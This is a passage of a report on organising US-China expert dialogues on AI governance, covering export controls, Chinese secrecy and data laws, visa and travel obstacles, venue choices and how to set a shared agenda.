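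It is hard to say whether the rules keep American research safe. Jason Day, a Pentagon official, told a 2025 workshop that there was an urgent need to understand the impact of research security policies, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025). The 80 terminations show that universities obeyed the rules, but not whether research became safer as a result.

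### Export controls on knowledge

A centre can break American export law without shipping anything, because explaining a controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it, whether the conversation happens in China or the United States. Lawyers call it a "deemed export" when it happens in the United States. The Commerce Department runs the main rules, which cover technology with both civilian and military uses, such as the know-how for making advanced chips.

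Most academic work falls outside these rules. In 1985 President Reagan directed that the results of fundamental research should remain as open as possible, and the export rules follow that directive. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains that, to qualify, researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted limits on publication for security or commercial reasons. They can then generally discuss the work even with colleagues from China. Otherwise they may need a licence, depending on the technology, what the listener will use it for, and the listener's nationality and employer.

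Information that is already public is also exempt, including talks at conferences open to interested members of the public. A closed workshop does not qualify, so a speaker who describes unpublished technical work there has to rely on the exemption for fundamental research.

At a meeting on how two countries could check that neither is secretly training a dangerous AI system, a speaker needs no licence to present a published proposal for monitoring data centres. But a speaker who also advises a chip company may well be making an illegal export by describing, from the company's confidential documents, how its next processor will report what it is running. A question from the audience can quickly lead a speaker from the published proposal to the confidential details. Discussions of military AI need extra care, because technical help with weapons falls under separate, stricter arms rules. Carrying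 unpublished technical files to China on a laptop can also be an export, so speakers should leave them at home.

Partners on the US Entity List call for the most caution. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the list, and according to the University of Georgia's *Export Control*, anyone supplying it with an item the export rules cover needs a licence, which the government presumes it will refuse. Published research falls outside the rules, so an American could still discuss a published paper with one of the academy's scientists.

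The exemption may narrow. Mondaq describes growing doubt in Washington about whether open research is an advantage or a weakness, beginning with a presidential memorandum from the last week of the first Trump administration, which the Biden administration then implemented. University lawyers who expect tighter rules are likely to interpret the current ones strictly.

### Repeating the Fudan workshop

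Suppose an American university centre wants to repeat the March 2026 workshop at Fudan in spring 2027. The original took place four months before the Pentagon listed Fudan. A foundation grant would cover the whole cost, and the centre plans to take two lawyers, a political scientist and a computer scientist who also has a Pentagon grant for machine learning research.

The Section 1286 ban does not stop the workshop, because the foundation is paying for it and it is not research in a proposal for Pentagon money. The proposed government-wide grant rule would not apply either, provided the foundation also covers overheads. Section 117 matters only if Fudan or another foreign source gives the university a large sum. Export controls allow the discussion as long as the speakers keep to published work and to law and policy.

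The computer scientist also has to consider federal law, which requires research agencies to have policies against "malign foreign talent recruitment programs". In these programs, a foreign body rewards a researcher for such things as passing on unpublished results or hiding the relationship. Under the U.S. Code's *Malign foreign talent recruitment program prohibition*, the policies may not forbid talks, publications or international conferences unless a listed institution funds, organises or manages the activity. Fudan's centre was an organiser in March, so a repeat on the same terms would lose this protection.

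Losing it leaves an agency free to restrict attendance, though it does not make the workshop illegal. The scientist has to find out whether the agency has imposed a restriction. The scientist would also be wise to refuse a free flight, a fee or a visiting title from Fudan, because travel and titles both count as compensation in the definition of a malign programme. A visiting title would also make the five-year mitigation rule relevant.

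The university might still refuse, because its research office has to weigh a one-day workshop against the risk to all its federal research income, and gets no credit for approving the trip. Ohio State University agreed in August 2026 to pay $2.1 million to settle allegations that it had failed to disclose employees' ties to Chinese institutions in federally funded projects. The University of Illinois, one of the 30 universities under audit, tells its researchers to use "extreme caution" with listed institutions, even in informal collaborations and visits.

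Some universities keep stricter lists of their own. The University of Southern California (USC) has a list, *Other high risk institutions*, that draws on the work of the House Select Committee on China and includes Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang universities. USC warns that it may not permit collaboration with them, depending on its nature and extent. Moving the workshop from Fudan to Peking University could therefore solve a USC professor's legal problem, but USC might still not permit it.

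Tongji University would be a better host because it is not on the Section 1286 list, it is in the same city, and its scholars helped run the March event. Fudan's scholars could come as guests. The protection for conferences should then apply, but so would the Pentagon's general warning about individuals from listed institutions. Alternatively, the Safe AI Forum could organise the workshop, as it did before, and invite the Americans individually. Either way, the centre should give its research office the agenda, budget, participants' names and slides at the start, because an office that has to ask for them one at a time will probably refuse before it has them all.

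### What Chinese law forbids a scholar to share

The Chinese host faces harsher rules. A mistake could send a Chinese scholar to prison, while an American would most likely lose a grant.

The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China revised in 2024, protects information on defence, diplomacy, the economy, science and technology, and major government decisions, at three levels of secrecy. The revision also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. This category is a problem for AI governance because it could easily cover an unpublished draft of a rule on AI models or the minutes of an expert committee. Many of the best-connected Chinese participants advise ministries, so they hold such material.

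Under China's criminal law, anyone who unlawfully gives state secrets or "intelligence" to a foreign organisation usually faces five to ten years in prison, and life in the worst cases. The Supreme People's Court has interpreted intelligence as information bearing on national security and interests that is not yet public, or that should not be. Scholars cannot always know in advance whether a remark meets that definition.

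The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law goes further. It covers stealing, buying or illegally providing documents and data "related to national security and interests", even if they are not secret, and it does not define that phrase. Foreign organisations that fund such acts are also liable. In spring 2023, police raided offices of Capvision, a consultancy that connected clients with paid experts, and state television accused it of helping foreign clients obtain secrets. An American think tank that pays a Chinese professor for a background paper is doing something quite different, but the professor's employer may see a resemblance. It is safer to commission the paper through the university, with both sides intending to publish it.

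Foreign scholars are at risk too. In September 2019 Chinese authorities detained Nobu Iwatani, a Japanese historian of China who was visiting Beijing at the invitation of a state research academy. The foreign ministry said he had material involving state secrets. The authorities released him after about two months.

China's rules on sending data abroad are easier to satisfy than their reputation suggests. The Data Security Law requires an official assessment before "important data" can leave the country, and the Personal Information Protection Law sets conditions for exporting personal information. The internet regulator relaxed both requirements in March 2024. Data from academic cooperation can leave freely if it contains no personal information and no important data, and organisations need not treat data as important unless the authorities have told them it is or announced it publicly.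 Ordinary personal details of fewer than 100,000 people a year are also exempt in most cases. Sensitive details such as medical records are not, so a joint survey on AI in hospitals that sent patients' records abroad would need a contract in a form the regulator has approved.

Two Chinese colleagues could therefore email an American co-author a table comparing published regulations without any formality. They could not do the same with the results of safety tests that a state laboratory ran for a ministry, or with records of real incidents at AI companies, which the American side would probably most like to see. Under rules from 2018, if a foreign journal requires a copy of the data from government-funded research used in an article, the scholar must also give the data to their employer before publication.

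China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. If a US department investigates an American university and asks for records of a joint project, the Chinese partner may be unable to provide them, and its silence will look like concealment to officials in Washington. The two centres can reduce this risk if each keeps a full set of the agreements, budgets and correspondence from the start.

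A Chinese university's secrecy office often checks a paper or talk before it goes to a foreign audience. The check takes time, and a cautious reviewer may remove the most interesting parts. Chinese scholars can speak freely about laws in force, drafts the government has issued for public comment and their own published work. American guests usually ask first which ministry favours which policy, and Chinese scholars will be much more careful about discussing that.

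## Getting people into the same room

A Chinese scholar with a grant and a cleared paper still needs permission to leave China and to enter the United States. An American scholar travelling to China needs a visa and, often, the agreement of a wary university. Either trip can be cancelled a few days before the meeting, after the organisers have paid for the hotel.

### Chinese scholars travelling to the United States

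For a workshop or a few days of talks, a Chinese scholar normally applies for a B-1 business visa, which covers conferences. A visiting fellowship usually needs a J-1 exchange visa. Presidential Proclamation 10043, from 2020, denies student and exchange visas to postgraduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military-civil fusion policy. It was still in force in 2024, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s US embassy cautions students after ‘interrogating, harassing’ treatment at Washington airport*. The proclamation does not cover B-1 visas, so a computer scientist from a university close to the defence industry might get into the country for a two-day meeting but not for a semester.

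After interviewing the applicant, an officer at an American consulate can approve the visa, refuse it, or hold the application for "administrative processing", during which other agencies check the applicant's background. These checks have no fixed time limit, and an AI specialist is more likely to face them than a historian.

Consular officers refused 20.21% of Chinese applicants for B visas in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate*, down from 25.37% in its figures for the year before. Both rates exclude refusals that officers later reversed. They cover tourists and business people as well as scholars, so a professor with a permanent post and an American invitation probably does better. Students can do much worse. At the University of Science and Technology of China, two of the 50 students eligible for state scholarships to study in the United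 States in 2022 got visas, an administrator there said in Times Higher Education's *US-China ‘paranoia’ is ‘hurting universities and students’* (2023).

Many established scholars hold ten-year visas and need no new interview unless their visa is cancelled. Two FBI agents stopped Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations, at Los Angeles airport as he was about to fly home, and crossed out his visa (Perlez, 2019, *FBI Bars Some China Scholars From Visiting the U.S. Over Spying Fears*, New York Times, reprinted by ABS-CBN). Wang Wen, who heads a think tank in Beijing, lost his visa after attending a conference at the Carter Center in Atlanta. He could have applied for a single-entry visa by listing his addresses, phone numbers and travel over 15 years, but he found the questions too intrusive and stayed away. Both men are the kind of scholar who joins a Track 2 dialogue, and neither works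 in a laboratory.

Even a valid visa does not guarantee entry, because border officers make the final decision at the airport. According to China's foreign ministry, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers in Seattle turned back about 20 Chinese scholars with valid visas in April 2026 while they were on their way to academic conferences. *China urges travelers to avoid Seattle airport* (Associated Press, 2026) and *China tells travellers to use caution after 'malicious' US border checks* (CNA) were published without a reply from CBP. *The Absurd Reality of Rejecting Foreign Scholars at the Border* (Caixin, 2026) reported that nobody had specified which conferences the scholars were going to. The public account therefore comes only from the Chinese government. On 5 November the Chinese consulate in Los Angeles issued a similar warning about Honolulu, saying that officers there had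 searched travellers' devices, revoked their visas and held them in a federal detention centre before deporting them (*Chinese consulate warns Chinese nationals of arbitrary questioning, detention risks*, Global Times, 2026).

Nicholas Burns, then the US ambassador in Beijing, said in 2024 that 99.9% of Chinese student visa holders entered the United States without a problem, and that his government had issued more than 105,000 visas to Chinese students, scholars and their dependants in 2023. The East is Read's *The unbearable weight of 0.1% visa rejections* presents his figure alongside accounts from students whom border officers questioned for hours while searching their phones, laptops and notes. The Chinese embassy in Washington counted nearly 300 citizens questioned and sent back between July 2021 and April 2024, including more than 70 students with valid papers, according to Sing Tao's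 *20名中国学者遭美机场盘查拒绝入境* (2026) ("20 Chinese scholars questioned at a US airport and refused entry"). Officers asked them about Communist Party membership, research fields and funding.

These figures are consistent. One in a thousand of 105,000 people is about 105, and the embassy's count of students with valid papers, which it calls incomplete, works out at about 25 a year. The risk is tiny for students as a whole but could be serious for those in AI, because Sing Tao reports that those sent back were concentrated in fields such as AI and information science. Nobody publishes a refusal rate for AI researchers. Burns was also describing the Biden years. In 2025 a group of US senators wrote that CBP appeared to be denying entry more often and questioning travellers more harshly (Senator Warren's office's *Letter on CBP Misconduct at Ports of Entry*).

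Prominent Chinese delegations can still enter the United States. In February 2026, Da Wei of CISS spent five days in New York with a group that included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, according to CISS's *Da Wei Attends the Third Meeting of the China-U.S. Senior-level Track Two* (2026). Less well-known scholars have more reason to worry, and Caixin mentions scholars who have given up American conferences for good. *U.S. Visa Vetting Policy Threatens Academic Exchanges* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that several academic associations have cancelled plans to meet in the United States since 2025. More than 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter asking for their 2026 world congress to be moved from Philadelphia.

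### American scholars travelling to China

In November 2024, after China released three Americans in a prisoner swap, the State Department lowered its travel advisory for mainland China from Level 3 ("reconsider travel") to Level 2 ("exercise increased caution") on its four-level scale. Many American universities require special approval for student trips to Level 3 countries, so the change made ordinary visits easier to arrange. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Clouded Vision* notes that critics worried the swap would encourage Beijing to detain more Americans.

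The U.S. State Department's *Travel advisory* (2026), dated 4 September, still warns of wrongful detention and of exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country. A traveller may learn of a ban only at the airport and may be unable to contest it in court. Chinese authorities have questioned, detained or expelled academics, among others. The department sees a higher risk for people with past or present ties to the US government and for Americans of Chinese descent. A typical Track 2 delegation includes several people from each group, because former officials know how Washington works and Chinese-American scholars often understand both sides best.

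The US-China Education Trust (USCET), a non-profit that promotes exchange, is less worried. Its *Academic travel* describes exit bans on academics as rare and says that entry is smooth in the vast majority of cases if a visitor's papers match the purpose of the trip. It also cites a survey of more than 500 China scholars by Sheena Chestnut Greitens and Rory Truex, in which about 9% reported being "invited to tea", a euphemism for questioning by the authorities, and 5% had had difficulty getting a visa. Among those who worked in archives, 26% had been refused access. The results first appeared in 2020, before China widened its espionage law, so they may understate the present difficulty.

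Some American scholars never get a visa because of what they study, according to USCET's *Working Group Report* (2026). Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, told a webinar in 2024 that delays and refusals once mainly affected people who wrote about subjects like the Tiananmen massacre, but now extended to "broader geopolitical issues" (Domino Theory). Those could easily include AI policy. A delay can also stop someone from attending an event. Michael Pillsbury, an adviser to the White House on China, missed a Beijing forum in April 2019 because his visa did not come in time (Lu, *Calls made for ceasefire in 'visa war' targeting Chinese and US academics*).

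Many Americans decline before they ever apply. *Clouded Vision* describes an invitation to take five young scholars to a forum in China on health, a less sensitive subject than AI, with the hosts paying. Two of the five never answered. The other three were enthusiastic at first but withdrew within days, so the person invited to lead them turned the invitation down. The essay attributes such reluctance partly to fear of stigma at home and partly to the journey, since there were 89 direct flights a week between the two countries, compared with 340 before the pandemic. Some American universities also forbid staff to accept Chinese money for flights and hotels, which conflicts with the usual arrangement in which the host pays for rooms.

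Visitors who do arrive learn less than they used to. Chinese contacts have become reluctant to talk to foreigners one to one or share data with them, partly because they fear official attention. In 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut foreign subscribers off from several collections, including dissertations and statistical yearbooks. Scholars of AI regulation can't appeal to the two governments' science and technology agreement for access, because since December 2024 it has covered only government research in the hard sciences. Chinese laws and draft rules on AI are mostly public, but researchers need interviews to find out how officials apply them.

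### Permission from the employer

According to Michigan Public (2022), China's education ministry has required scholars to get their university's permission for all overseas trips and collaborations since 2016, and universities began applying the rule to online events in September 2020.

At Peking University, for example, staff and students who want to join an online conference with a foreign organiser must apply at least 15 days ahead, on the same form as for a trip abroad, and attach an invitation that sets out the theme, topics and agenda. The same applies if the organiser is in Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan. After a trip abroad, the group's leader must hand in a report with photographs within 15 days. Human Rights in China, a critic of Beijing, published the texts in *HRIC Comment on and Translation of Peking University's Rules* (2020) and regards the rules as a threat to academic freedom.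 Scholars on the mainland told Times Higher Education, in *Elite Chinese institution puts limits on joining foreign webinars* (2020), that the rules were not a major change.

Jia Qingguo, a professor of international relations at Peking University, thought the controls had gone too far. In 2021 he put a proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a state advisory body he belonged to. He wrote that some institutes required two people's approval for a meeting with foreigners and a detailed report afterwards, and did not let a scholar meet the same foreigner more than twice a year. Some scholars had missed conferences because approval came too late. Jia accepted strict checks on the few experts with access to confidential information but wanted them lifted for everyone else, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s restrictions on overseas academic exchanges ‘could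 harm policy’*.

A limit of two meetings a year would make a standing working group impossible. Since CISS ran online groups with the University of Pennsylvania for four months in 2026, either its rules are looser or it can get exceptions. How strictly an employer applies the rules probably depends on the subject and on who is asking. In 2022 Chinese security and education officials stopped scholars from taking part in the annual conference of the Association for Asian Studies, many of whose members study Chinese history and politics. In 2025 state employees in many cities needed approval even for private trips abroad, and the authorities had banned official trips for "ordinary research, exchange and study" (Deccan Herald's *China tightens leash on foreign travel for govt employees*, reprinting The New York Times). Chinese delegations still went to Dubai, London and New York, evidently because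 dialogues that the foreign ministry values don't count as ordinary.

China has restricted foreign travel by prominent university researchers for years. In 2026 it began requiring leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get government approval before going abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By September the spouses and children of some executives needed approval too, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)). Organisers who want engineers from those companies to attend a meeting will have the best chance if they hold it in China.

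A regulation in force since 15 September 2026 also lets ministries stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The lawyers Song and Guan conclude that this requires an actual violation, and that a person's job or employer is not enough. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) shows that officials must normally give the person written reasons, unless national security might suffer. A scholar could therefore find out at the airport that they cannot travel, as an American might.

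### Americans studying in China

More than 11,000 Americans studied in mainland China in 2018–19 but only 211 did in 2021–22, when its borders were largely closed, according to the South China Morning Post's *Number of Americans studying in mainland China falls sharply*. Those figures leave out Americans taking full degrees at Chinese universities. Burns put the number of American students in China at about 350 in June 2023 and about 800 a year later, while other estimates for 2024 were in the low thousands. The United States had 254,458 Chinese students in 2025–26, according to the Institute of International Education's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026). Even if 3,000 Americans were studying in China, Chinese students in the United States would outnumber them by more than 80 to one.

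This will affect the exchanges in ten or twenty years, when today's students would be taking over from people like Kahl and Sacks. China has plenty of scholars who have lived in the United States and follow its politics in English, while the United States will have few who can read a draft AI rule in Chinese and call a former classmate to ask what the ministry meant by it. Xi Jinping offered in 2023 to receive 50,000 young Americans over five years, but a two-week tour is too short to gain that kind of knowledge. USCET also warns that time in China can lengthen the checks for a US security clearance, which may deter students who want to work on policy.

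### Meeting somewhere else

At a neutral venue, Chinese participants don't need an American visa, and sometimes nobody needs a visa in advance. Chinese and American citizens can both enter Dubai and Singapore for a short stay without applying beforehand, whereas a Chinese scholar needs a visa for Geneva, Venice or London. A neutral venue is usually the most expensive choice because both delegations have to fly. It also keeps the group small, since senior officials like those who received the IDAIS scientists in Beijing and Shanghai would not fly to Dubai for an afternoon. Participants probably speak most candidly at a neutral venue, though the Chinese participants still need their employer's approval and still have to report back.

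Singapore is well placed to host these meetings, but its universities want to keep working with both countries and have to be careful with each. Hong Kong is cheaper for mainland participants, and Americans can enter without a visa. Georgetown and the University of Hong Kong held their second annual exchange there in May 2026, adding a scholars' dialogue to what had been a student event, according to Georgetown University's *Georgetown Initiative Convenes Students and Scholars for Second Annual Dialogue* (2026). The drawback is that people can speak less freely there. Since 23 March 2026 it has been a crime in Hong Kong to refuse to give police the password to a device in a national security case. The State Department says this applies even to passengers changing planes, so a delegation flying to Shanghai should consider whether to connect through Hong Kong.

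Holding a workshop alongside a large conference saves the cost of flights, but only people already attending the conference will come, and the workshop has to fit into whatever time is free in the schedule. This currently works better in Shanghai, during the World AI Conference, than at an American conference that Chinese scholars may be avoiding.

Video calls are the cheapest way to meet, but people speak least candidly on them. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so one side is always up late, and a Peking University professor needs 15 days' notice. The State Department advises Americans to assume that China's security services can read any message they send to or from the country, and it would be sensible to assume the same of calls. Video works well for people who already know each other and need to edit a draft or settle an agenda.

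Some partners accept the travel and take turns hosting. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Peking University held paired conferences in Beijing in July 2023 and Washington that October. The acknowledgements in *Scholarly Recoupling* (Kennedy 2024) list 23 scholars who took part in the project's two meetings, including Da Wei, and thank a dozen more who could attend only one. Their reasons probably varied, but an organiser planning a pair of meetings can expect about a third of the participants to attend only one.

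### From invitation to arrival

Suppose an American centre invites six Chinese scholars to a two-day workshop in Washington in October 2027. The timings below are estimates. Nobody has counted how many such trips fail at each step, but the documented cases suggest that failure is most common at the third.

1. Six months ahead, the two centres agree on the date, the names and at least two alternates. The Chinese partner finds out quietly whether anyone on the list is under travel restrictions, and who already holds a ten-year visa.
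2. Five months ahead, the American centre sends each scholar a formal invitation with the theme, topics, agenda and source of funding. The employer and the consulate will both read it, so it should be accurate and dull. "Comparing rules on testing AI models" will travel further than "Preventing an AI war".
3. The scholars apply to their employers. **This is where the plan is most likely to fail**, and often nobody says so. A scholar may simply stop answering or discover a teaching commitment. The American side should not announce any names until the approvals are in.
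4. As soon as an approval arrives, the scholar applies for a visa. This is the second most likely point of failure, especially for computer scientists, because administrative processing can outlast the time left.
5. Six weeks ahead, the organisers count. If fewer than four of the six have both approval and a visa, they move the meeting to Singapore or hold it online. Approval for Washington may not cover either, since Peking University's form asks for the host's country, so the scholars should include the alternative in their first application.
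6. The scholars fly in a day early, avoiding any airport their consulate has warned about. They carry the invitation, the agenda and a phone number that the host will answer at night, and leave unpublished work at home. Refusal at the border is the rarest failure, but it comes too late to bring in an alternate.

Americans going to Shanghai face less paperwork. The Chinese host issues the invitation letter and, under the September regulation, is responsible for its accuracy. A visitor who makes a false statement on a visa application can be banned for one to five years, so nobody should attend a workshop on a tourist visa. Visitors must also register within 24 hours of arrival, which a hotel will normally do for them. The most likely problem comes earlier, when the people invited decide not to go, so an organiser who needs five Americans should probably invite ten.

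## Agreeing what can be discussed

The two centres have to settle the agenda before they send invitations. It has to interest both delegations without getting any participant into trouble.

### How an agenda takes shape

The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 lacked this preparation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Ryan Hass, who leads the dialogue with CISS on the American side, called the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast from Geneva, because the two governments had not aligned their agendas beforehand. Two research centres could easily repeat the mistake if, for example, a session called "AI safety" brought a specialist in testing models from one side and a scholar of chip policy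 from the other. To avoid this, they can agree on the question each session should answer and the kind of person each side will send.

In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) advise organisers to keep the subject narrow, since participants who tried to discuss every harm from AI would cover each one only superficially. They also suggest treating the meeting as a joint inquiry, because people who think they are negotiating defend positions. Participants should be able to shape the results, even if the organisers arrive with proposals.

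Organisers also have to consider what a discussion might give away. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) looks for subjects that carry little risk of spreading the know-how for building dangerous systems or revealing how capable a country's systems are. Some safety techniques are too risky by this standard. For example, developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its behaviour, which makes it safer but also more useful, so explaining the method in detail could help a rival. Guest and Williams see little risk in comparing national regulations, discussing how companies audit their models, or agreeing on red lines, as the IDAIS scientists did. They say the same of some technical work, such as detecting when a system is behaving abnormally.

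### Subjects that stay off the agenda

Chinese participants have more reason to raise chip export controls than any other subject, but American scholars cannot change the controls. In November 2026 Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, and that Washington had cut back Chinese access to chips in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Carnegie Endowment article, Singer (2026) rejects any deal in which the United States eases the controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. He also convenes Track 2 dialogues on AI, so Chinese colleagues who propose such a deal to him already know he opposes it. Chips do come up in closed meetings on the wider economy, such as the National Committee's digital economy dialogue,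 but in an AI safety workshop they could easily take up the whole day.

Surveillance and censorship are awkward topics for both sides. The Chinese standards on political content that Wasil and Durgin quote also require a service to suspend any user who enters prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. An American who raises these rules is asking a Chinese colleague to judge party policy in front of foreigners. American law also makes a joint rule on content unlikely. Karman Lucero argued in Project Syndicate in 2024 that two recent Supreme Court decisions support treating algorithmic content moderation as protected speech, which leaves the government little room to regulate it.

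Either country can be a victim of disinformation made with AI, but Dong Ting of CISS, who has followed these dialogues for years, writes that the subject has "barely entered the conversation" and usually comes up as an accusation. She suggests that in a crisis the two governments take a few hours to consult before responding to a suspicious video. This would avoid an argument over who made it. Such arguments are probably why the subject has been so hard to discuss.

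Taiwan is missing from the agendas that Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and Cai Cuihong proposed in 2026, although a military accident involving AI would be especially dangerous there. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing for CISS, warns that fast, AI-assisted warfare raises the risk of escalation in "sensitive domains and regions", without naming any. Leaving Taiwan out lets a meeting go ahead, but a crisis there could still disrupt the exchange. China broke off direct talks between the two militaries after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, a White House official at the time, told KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the US government used Track 2 meetings to test ideas about what renewed military talks might cover and at what level they might be held.

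Experts disagree about whether to discuss military uses of AI. Guest and colleagues would rather avoid them, because people tend to see national security as a contest that one side must lose. The dialogue between Brookings and CISS, however, has focused on national security for seven years. The approaches differ partly because Guest and colleagues had meetings of computer scientists in mind, while the Brookings delegation includes former defence officials. Even at CISS, Sun thinks nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness soon. He would build on the principle that humans control nuclear weapons before starting detailed military talks. Hypothetical scenarios help because participants can work through a crisis without describing a real weapon.

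Some of these subjects do come up in closed meetings. Samm Sacks, who took part in several Track 2 discussions on AI in Beijing and Shanghai in summer 2026, told KPBS that people can be more candid there and feel no need to reach a public consensus. An organiser can therefore leave a subject off the printed programme and still allow time for it, if the other side knows beforehand.

### Where the two countries' documents overlap

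An organiser who wants safer subjects can start with what both countries have already put in writing. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, so he has an interest in finding topics for dialogue.

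The researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and finished the analysis by the end of June. They took government papers from a database of digital policy and a Concordia AI report, and added technical reports and white papers from leading AI companies. Because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people, they left out international declarations, think-tank reports, court decisions and local rules. They included two draft AI laws by Chinese experts, though neither was in force.

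The researchers sorted the material with AGORA, a classification of AI risks and policies from Georgetown University. They added one category for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, and another for using AI to improve safety. They read each document line by line and labelled the relevant passages, sometimes with several categories. This gave them 430 quotations, 241 of them Chinese. Two of them separately graded how far the countries agreed in each category and settled their differences by discussion.

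An overlap was strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some common understanding but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
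| Moderate | Failure under unusual conditions; bias and discrimination; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New institutions and rules; technical measures such as watermarks; evaluations; deliberate attacks on a system to find its faults; outside audits; licensing or registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on inputs such as chips and data; liability; pilot schemes |

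Only four of the 21 categories show strong overlap, and few people in either country would object to any of them. Even in these four, the Chinese evidence can be thin. For example, the category of bringing people together is graded strong partly because of the two draft laws and the lists of people who wrote Chinese technical standards.

The moderate grades are more useful to an organiser because they cover harder subjects, but they also hide the differences most likely to cause trouble. Both countries mention chemical weapons, for example. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was concerned with how much an AI system would help someone make such a weapon, beyond what they could find on the internet. CAICT, the Chinese state research body, tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", the heading it also used for gambling and pornography. So the Americans were measuring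 how much help a model gave, while the Chinese were checking whether it produced forbidden text. A 2024 Chinese standard did mention AI and the making of chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference.

Outside audits and registration pose the same problem, because the two sides understand them differently. American companies had promised independent testing as good in itself, whereas a white paper from the Chinese company Alibaba treated it as an option for firms that could not test their own systems. Registration in the United States meant reporting models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, while in China it meant filing the algorithms of services that could sway public opinion.

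Siddiqui and colleagues suggest which subjects each forum should discuss. They would leave it to the governments to discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies could take up reliability and product safety. They recommend that scholars discuss newer ideas such as model registration and thresholds for computing power, and that scientists' meetings such as IDAIS look at how AI could help make AI safer.

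The study has several weaknesses, most of which Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge. They did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders, so readers can't tell how often two people would have labelled a passage the same way, though an editor checked samples and the team discussed doubtful cases. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It is also hard to tell from published documents how officials apply them. The researchers add that dialogue would not necessarily do the most good in the areas where the two countries agree.

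### What has changed since 2024

At first the new administration avoided the word "safety", according to Siddiqui and colleagues, writing in 2025. They quoted Vice President JD Vance's remark that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In July 2025 Trump issued a plan for winning the AI race, along with measures to speed up data centres, promote exports and prevent "woke AI". By June 2026 the administration was again addressing AI risks, now as a matter of national security. According to Xiao, an executive order and a presidential memorandum that month dealt with cyber attacks, critical infrastructure, malicious use and the evaluation of the most advanced models.

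China moved in the same direction, with more emphasis on government control. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his speech to safety. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said AI must always remain under human control.

If Siddiqui and colleagues repeated their study now, they would probably find more agreement on cyber attacks and dangerous capabilities, but less on bias and registration. The US government now often treats bias as political slant, and the American reporting rule lapsed when Biden's order was revoked. These are guesses based on a handful of newer documents.

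The two governments have also moved further apart on international rules. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, an article in the Brazilian magazine *Veja*, reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. Xi had called for more coordination against AI's risks. An American centre that wants officials to read its report might do better to call a session "warning of AI incidents" than "international AI governance", even if the content is the same.

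### Testing a sample agenda

Suppose two centres plan a one-day workshop with three sessions. The table sets each beside the closest category in the study.

| Session | Closest category | Overlap in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI models to test other models for faults | Using AI to improve safety | Strong | No official agreement, but technical experts are interested |
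| Testing new models for help with cyber or biological attacks | Evaluations; dangerous capabilities | Moderate | Bessent expects the governments to exchange best practices on testing |
| Warning the other country of a serious AI incident | Disclosure of information | Weak | The presidents agreed in September to set up a channel |

The governments have gone furthest on an incident channel, the item with the weakest grade. Such a channel requires only a shared fear that one side will mistake an accident for an attack, so the two countries' laws don't have to be similar. The grades measure how closely two sets of documents resemble each other, so they are a poor guide to what governments will agree to do.

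Participants may misunderstand each other's terms. In the session on testing, the chair should ask early whether a test looks for forbidden content or for real help to an attacker. The session on incidents should define "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the hotline. The session on using AI to test AI could be short, since everyone is likely to agree.

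### What each side now proposes

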